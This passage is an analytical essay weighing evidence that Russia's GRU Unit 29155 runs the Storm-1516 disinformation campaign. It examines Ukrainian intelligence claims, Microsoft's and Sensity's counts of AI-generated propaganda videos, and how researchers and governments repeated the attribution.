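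One of them, named Stigal, created a Twitter account called Anonymous Poland. He used it to publish stolen credit card data and falsely blamed the leak on Bellingcat, the investigative group that has exposed many GRU officers. His team also published the names and photographs of Ukrainian soldiers' children, and again blamed Bellingcat. Bellingcat repeatedly reported the account, but Twitter decided it had not broken the rules. Stigal also posed as the Ukrainian nationalist group Right Sector to post Polish officials' personal data with insulting messages, and some of the officials reportedly believed the posts were real.

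Like Storm-1516's operators, Stigal's team borrowed a trusted name, used it to make Ukraine or a critic of Russia look bad, and relied on a platform to leave the material up. But many propagandists impersonate journalists, and Stigal's team worked with stolen data, whereas Storm-1516's operators invent their scandals. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Stigal or his colleagues worked on Storm-1516.

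The laboratory story is a better link. If Lyndell is right that Unit 29155 had long been promoting it, one of the unit's stories reached Dougan through the man the Ukrainians named. But that happened before the first known Storm-1516 operation.

The Insider's findings make the Ukrainian claim more plausible by countering the possible objection that assassins and saboteurs would have no interest in fake news. They can't replace evidence about Storm-1516 itself, because other GRU units and Russia's other intelligence services also have experience with propaganda.

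### Microsoft's thousand videos

Microsoft counted more than 1,000 AI-generated videos in the first three months of 2026, or about 11 a day. The count measures how much the operators made but is not evidence of who paid them.

Even a new story every day of the quarter would make only 90 stories, or roughly 11 videos per story. Microsoft may have counted several language versions or edits of the same video, or included many that hardly anybody saw.

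The Ukrainian Week writes that over 40% of the narratives in Microsoft's videos attacked support for Ukraine and about a third concerned elections. Meduza gives the same proportions for Bloomberg's own collection of stories since 2023. Meduza is more likely to be right, with The Ukrainian Week having attached Bloomberg's percentages to Microsoft's count, because two separate collections are unlikely to have the same proportions.

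Rosalie (2026) reported on 23 April that Ukrainian officials and the deepfake detection company Sensity had identified over 1,000 synthetic videos in a Russian campaign against Ukraine. The videos often showed supposed Ukrainian soldiers at the front telling invented stories of hopelessness, partly to damage morale and trust in their commanders. The campaign targeted Ukrainian soldiers and civilians as well as Western audiences. Rosalie does not describe it as Storm-1516, so this count should not be taken as confirming the other April figure, which is also a little over 1,000.

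The increase in output is equally consistent with new money from the GRU and with the same people using better software. The Ukrainian Week itself argues that AI has made convincing fakes affordable for almost anyone. A small contractor with a modest budget could now produce hundreds of videos a month. A few years ago, such a large output would have been stronger evidence of a state sponsor, because somebody would have had to hire actors, camera operators and editors.

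### How far to trust Ukrainian intelligence

Ukraine is at war with Russia and is Storm-1516's most frequent target. Its officials want Western governments to impose more sanctions and to treat these videos as part of a military campaign. A connection to the unit that poisoned the Skripals helps them make that case and attracts far more attention than a connection to a think tank. Publicly naming a serving officer may also make his superiors wonder who leaked the information.

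These motives are a reason to check the claims, but they don't make the claims false. Ukraine could have blamed Russia for Storm-1516 without naming a unit, a commander or an officer. Supplying such details is risky, because an ally with its own sources could show that they were wrong. A service that depends on Western partners for weapons and intelligence would harm itself by misleading them about the GRU.

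The Ukrainians also have unusual opportunities to learn about Unit 29155. Its hackers attacked Ukrainian networks, so Ukrainian investigators could study the damaged machines and trace the servers the hackers had used. Ukraine's security service and its computer emergency team both contributed to the allied advisory of 2024. That is good evidence that they understand the unit's hacking, but it doesn't guarantee that they know about its payments to propagandists.

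European officials evidently regard the CCD as a serious partner too. In June 2026 the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) and the CCD published *Beyond the Battlefield*, a joint study of Russian disinformation about Ukraine's plans to join the EU, with a foreword by Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief. This collaboration makes it harder to dismiss the CCD as a mere wartime press office, but it isn't evidence for what another Ukrainian body told Bloomberg about Unit 29155.

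It is harder to tell whether the Ukrainian claims are independent of the earlier ones. They closely resemble what Belton and the Treasury published in 2024, including the same officer, an AI server and GRU money. The Ukrainians may have reached the same conclusions from their own intercepts, which would make the agreement strong evidence. They may instead have started from Belton's article or from intelligence that allies shared.

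Belton said only that a European intelligence service gave her the documents. That service could in principle be Ukrainian, though nothing published shows that it was. If it was, Bloomberg's report would repeat the same service's earlier findings, and the evidence for the payments would come from one source instead of two.

The Western officials whom Bloomberg cites also believe that the GRU backs Storm-1516, and they have less to gain from saying so than the Ukrainians do. Their view supports a general GRU role, but Meduza does not attribute the claims about servers, AI tools or Kushnir to them, so those details still depend on the Ukrainians.

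### How others have treated the claims

Researchers and governments did not make much stronger claims after Bloomberg's report. The British kept their vague wording about the CGE in May, and gnidaproject was more cautious about the GRU that month than it had been a year earlier.

In June the Gnida Project described Storm-1516 as "linked" to both the GRU and the Presidential Administration, and referred readers to Bloomberg and NBC for an explanation of how the operation works. In the same passage it called the network "almost certainly" an offshoot of Prigozhin's organisation, so it was more confident about the operators' origins than about who gave them orders.

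The SDA leak gave another reason to doubt that the GRU alone controls Storm-1516. Within weeks of the Ukrainian claims about Unit 29155, the Ukrainian technology news site dev.ua identified the "contractors" in the leaked report on the Dubai apartment story as Storm-1516's.

By September, the attribution had begun to appear without its source. DFRLab's phrase "publicly attributed" does not make clear whether the accuser was the US Treasury, which had not named Storm-1516, or a Ukrainian service that had shown no documents.

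CORRECTIV's reporters were more careful in November, when they had Dougan's files. Bernhard wrote that, according to American and European authorities, the CGE was linked to the GRU. The files included receipts from Khoroshenky, but the reporters still had to rely on what others had published for information about his employer.
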